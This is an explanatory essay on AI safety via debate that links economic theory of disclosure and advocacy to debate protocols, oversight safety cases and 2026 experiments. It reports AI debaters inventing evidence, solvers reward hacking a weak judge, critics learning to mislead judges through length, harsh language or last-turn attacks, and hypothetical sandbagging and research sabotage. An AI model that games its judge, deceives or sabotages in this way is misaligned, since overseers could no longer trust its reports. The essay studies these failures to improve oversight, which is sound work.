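Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot forge a proof. A seller with quality 5 gains by proving it, so a shrewd buyer infers from silence that the quality is at most 4. A seller with quality 4 then gains by proving it too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so every seller except one with quality 1 has a reason to prove the quality. A naive buyer who takes silence to mean average quality will overrate products of quality 1 and 2, because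 their sellers stay silent.

In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can make up for a buyer's naivety. If the seller has a rival who also knows the quality but wants the buyer to think it is low, one of the two gains by correcting any mistake the buyer makes. The rival proves the quality when it is 1, and the seller proves it when it is 5, so even a naive buyer learns the truth.

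The result holds only if both parties know the truth and can prove it, the buyer can recognize a proof, and the parties' interests are opposed. Two firms that sell the same risky product may both want buyers to overrate it, and two AI systems with a shared aim might likewise leave each other's false claims unchallenged.

### Talk that the judge cannot check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case in 1982, in which an informed party can make any claim but can't prove it. In the earlier example, an AI system wants a dial set 0.1 higher than is right, and the right setting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This time the system only gives advice, and the developer sets the dial. If the developer believed exact figures, the system would report 0.1 more than the right setting.

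In the most informative equilibrium, the system reports "low" when the right setting is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the developer sets the dial to 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. At exactly 0.3, the system prefers 0.4, which is halfway between those two settings, so it is indifferent between the reports. If its bias is 0.25 or more, its reports carry no information. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the developer ignores the reports and the system has no reason to make them informative.

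Adding an opponent does not solve this. Suppose two debaters care only about winning, and each can say anything without effort or penalty, whether it is right or wrong. Their possible statements and rewards then don't depend on the truth, so whatever rule the judge follows, a debater's chance of winning in equilibrium is the same when it is right as when it is wrong. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves the related point that an uninformative equilibrium always exists, so competition alone guarantees no improvement.

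They also tested six pairs of language models on finding errors in another model's answers. In four pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, and debaters often invented evidence or sounded surer than they should have. Asking the debaters to help each other worked better. Chen and colleagues offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but it assumes that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge, and it compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best one of collaboration. The experiment is useful evidence about prompting, but an overseer who doubts the debaters' aims cannot assume they want to help.

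Debate can therefore favor the truth only if the truth limits what each side can show. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give an example. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were more often followed by higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one arguing each side, know all 40 relevant cases. Of these, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each economist, which both can easily supply.

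The politician can still learn which side has more cases by announcing an arbitrary ranking of the cases and siding with whoever presents the highest-ranked one. The side with 32 cases holds the top one 80% of the time. If the politician ranks sets of four cases instead, the stronger side can choose from 35,960 sets and the weaker side from only 70, so the chance of siding with the wrong economist falls from 20% to 0.2%.

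The politician must stick to the announced ranking, and the economists must be able to search their sets. The rule also rewards the number of arguments rather than their quality, so if one well-documented case should outweigh 32 doubtful ones, the politician will nearly always choose wrongly.

### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides already have their evidence. In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who should look for it. Suppose a government can expand a program, cut it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence for each change costs 6 and succeeds 40% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one change, the government should make that change. If it turns up for both or neither, the government should leave the program alone. The government can base the searchers' pay only on the final decision.

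An advocate for expansion wins when its own search succeeds and the other advocate's search fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of 25 for winning therefore pays an average of 6, just enough to cover the search. Two advocates cost 12 on average.

A single investigator who receives a bonus for either change has less reason to search both sides. Searching one side produces a change 40% of the time, and searching both raises this only to 48%, because a second piece of evidence may cancel the first. For those 8 percentage points to make the second search worthwhile, the bonus has to be 75, and the investigator costs 36 on average. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would not make a change any more likely, so no bonus would be large enough.

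The critical assumption is that pay depends only on the decision. If the government could pay 15 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would search both sides for an average payment of 12, the same as two advocates. A developer that can verify every bug an AI reviewer finds can likewise reward each finding, and may not need an opposing advocate. The case for advocates is stronger when the developer can reward only the final verdict.

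### What happened in mock trials

In the 1970s John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind compared adversarial hearings, in which each side has its own lawyer, with inquisitorial ones, in which one person investigates for the court. In one experiment, they first led people to expect a certain verdict. That expectation influenced their judgments less when two opposing lawyers presented the facts than when one neutral person did.

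Another experiment let law students pay to uncover facts. Students who represented a client searched harder than students who worked for the court, but mainly when the early facts went against their client. This supports the idea that advocates put in more effort. But the extra effort went to the weaker side, so the judge heard a more evenly balanced set of facts than the set available to the students. An overseer who hears equally good arguments from two AI systems might similarly mistake a one-sided question for a close one.

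In 2000 Michael Block and co-authors reported an experiment comparing ways of uncovering hidden facts in a trial. Questioning by a neutral judge worked better when only one party knew the damaging fact. Questioning by the parties worked better when the opponent had a hint of it. These were small studies in artificial trials, so they cannot settle which legal system is better. But the second result fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory, in which a rival corrects a falsehood only if it knows enough to do so.

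### Short sellers as opponents

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit from finding problems that a company has hidden. If such opponents keep companies honest, making short selling easier should improve company accounts. Between 2005 and 2007, under Regulation SHO, the American market regulator tested removing a restriction on when traders could sell short. It lifted the restriction for about 1,000 of the 3,000 stocks in an index, choosing every third stock from a list ranked by trading volume.

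In 2016 Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Jonathan Karpoff reported that companies in the pilot manipulated their earnings less while it ran, and that the difference disappeared afterward. Bernard Black and co-authors later reanalyzed the pilot and found no sign that it had increased short selling or managers' fear of it, and no support for the reported effect on earnings manipulation. Fang, Huang and Karpoff published a reply defending their result.

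Davidson Heath and co-authors raised the broader problem that researchers had used the same pilot to study dozens of different outcomes. If a policy has no effect on any of 60 unrelated outcomes, about three will still look significant at the usual 5% level. The claim about accounts is therefore much weaker than one would expect from a large, nearly random trial. Short sellers could still influence accounts even if the pilot had no effect, since the restriction may have hindered them too little for its removal to matter.

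### How a judge can check one step of a long argument

The AI theory of debate begins with a judge who can check a small claim but not a large one. Suppose a debater says that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The debater must state the totals of the two halves. If the original total is wrong, at least one of these two must be wrong too, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong total and the debater splits it again. After ten rounds, one number is left and the judge looks it up.

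Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei generalized this idea in 2018. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if that took longer than the age of the universe. Unlike the judge in Sornwanee's model, who counts arguments, this judge checks a step.

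Perfect play requires debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that can arise without it, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had appeared in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater splits a claim into, say, 100 steps, one of which is false, but doesn't know which one. The opponent may be sure that there is a mistake but lack the computing power to find it. If it challenges a step at random, it loses 99 times out of 100. The judge can't just side with the opponent, because a sound argument of 100 steps would look the same.

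One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out that a programmer would then have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. They propose a different rule, first published in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into steps, and another, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

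With 100 steps and one hidden mistake, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being correct. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it cannot point to a probability that is wrong in a predictable direction, so its trick no longer works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's.

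The rule also makes it harder for an honest prover to get a true claim accepted. If all 100 steps are true and necessary, each 99% estimate is only one point too low, but together the errors are enough to defeat the argument. The protocol therefore accepts a true claim only if it has at least one stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false claims.

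The definition of stability turned out to be easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined as coauthors on the July 2026 version.

### Arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the debater has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. An opponent that picks a paper at random from the supposed two thirds therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, since one sixth is a quarter of two thirds.

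If the debater instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to change the answer, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the debater then loses, so honest debaters have to find less sensitive arguments.

A debate may need several rounds before it reaches something a human can judge. If each of three rounds has a one-in-four chance of success, a single debate exposes a false claim only one time in 64. Repeating the debate about 300 times raises the chance to 99%. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 small claims produced by splitting a claim into 99 parts three times over. A developer that ran the debate only once could try to deter lies with a penalty, but by the arithmetic of the inspection game, the penalty would have to be 63 times what the debater gains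 from an undetected lie.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, not only on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, the honest estimator's strategy depends on the prover it faces. A debater with a dominant strategy doesn't need the ability to predict its opponent, which is the part of rationality that the agents in the simulated town lacked. A dominant strategy should also be easier to learn in training.

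Both protocols treat human judgment as a black box that answers each question but reveals nothing else. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol with this kind of access can do substantially better than theirs. They conclude that covering more problems will require relaxing the black-box assumption, perhaps by using some known structure in people's judgments.

### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

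These theorems also assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. Occasional random mistakes matter little if the debate can be repeated, but a debater can steer the debate toward mistakes it can predict. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of questions, and a dishonest debater can choose among 100 unrelated lines of argument. The chance that at least one of them ends in a question the judge gets wrong is 63%. A judge who does very well on randomly chosen questions may therefore be easy for a strategic debater to fool.

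A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. With three judges deciding by majority, the chance in this example falls from 63% to about 3% if they err independently, but stays at 63% if they all err on the same questions. Konstantinos Voudouris and co-authors argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also identifies such errors as a weak point of debate.

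Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured one kind of predictable error. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then changed one side's style of argument while keeping the facts the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The changes moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the change swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is not an estimate for debates in general. But training a debater would select arguments in a similar way, since training reinforces whatever wins.

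### What a safety argument would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on this theory. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Debate is supposed to train the system to be honest. The developer would have to defend four claims:

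- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
- In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low after release because training continues.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The claim about equilibrium fails if a debater avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. This resembles sandbagging, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The claim about wrong answers holds only if the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments and judges reliably reward correct answers to the questions that reach them.

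The last claim depends less on debate than on where the system works. In the sketch, one copy can only answer questions. Another runs experiments in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report. The developer then resets the data center. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable there, but not for a system that could cause a disaster with one action. Buhl and colleagues did not think a strong safety argument of this kind was possible yet. Most experiments since then address the narrower question of whether hearing a debate makes a judge more accurate.

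### Whether people judge better after a debate

In early experiments that found a benefit from debate, the debaters could usually read something the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had the text of a science-fiction story, and the judges had to answer questions about it without seeing it. Debate may help in this setting mainly by passing on information from the text, so the benefit doesn't show that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but cannot work out what follows from them.

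In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about science and technology that most people know little about, such as whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, one assigned the true answer and the other a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. People chose an answer before and after reading the debate. Across all versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

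Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but guessing would score 50%, so people still did not do much better than chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so some of its rise may be a return toward the average.

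When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and weighted each one by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so an overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

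The same debates helped AI judges much less. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for six of the models that Carro and colleagues tested without first giving them a belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
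| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the models to start from a general belief about each topic, and this belief was false half the time. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but helped the other large models little.

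Results from panels of AI judges largely fit the argument about shared errors. When copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when seven judges came from different models and had different personas. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

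In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows the critic's effect on a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

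| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Effect of critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first shrinks to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize.

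Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. It makes sense, since a judge who simply follows a critic can be no more accurate than the critic. The judges' own ability may matter too. The follow-up *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. Debate would then be useful only to an overseer who needs a critic's help but can still check the critic's claims.

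Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique was as useful as a longer exchange. The critic could also agree with the proposer, and nobody trained either side to win. These results are good evidence that a second opinion helps, but they do not show whether competition makes debaters honest.

### What debaters learn when they train to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging its answers. In the debate version, they also trained a copy of the stronger model to criticize each solution before the judge decided, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. Neither kind of training used the correct answers. The researchers used those only to measure the results and, in a separate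 comparison run, to reward correct solutions directly.

| Source of solver's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so it needs a method that does not get worse with more training.

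Debate worked this well only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless the rules prevent it.

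Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it learned to agree at first and attack in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

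Yet the solver's answers kept improving, and it ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still brings four times the expected reward of a wrong one, so training pushes the solver toward correct answers. But the verdicts would be nearly useless to anyone who wanted to know whether a particular solution was correct.

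Wells and colleagues report a single training run of each kind and tuned the prompts more for debate than for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used, which their model could mostly solve from the start. Although their main results differ, both studies found that debate improved the solver's answers and that an unrestricted critic learned to mislead the judge. The critic's behavior is a problem for the safety argument of Buhl and colleagues, because training could lead the debaters to an equilibrium in which the critic is dishonest.

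It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the opponent. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many answers and keeping those that do best with the judge. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. But selecting the best arguments on both sides helped the solver no more than selecting only the solver's answers against a fixed critic. Together with the finding that rebuttals add nothing, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a competent critique at all. Economists' arguments for opposed interests would matter more if the critic had a reason not to report a mistake.

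There is less evidence on the protocols with the strongest theorems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to answer questions about long texts and found that they did not learn to reason truthfully. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's equilibrium and what training can reach, and deny that the small size of their models explains the failure. But both agents started from a one-billion-parameter model, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is a poor test of what the protocol rewards.
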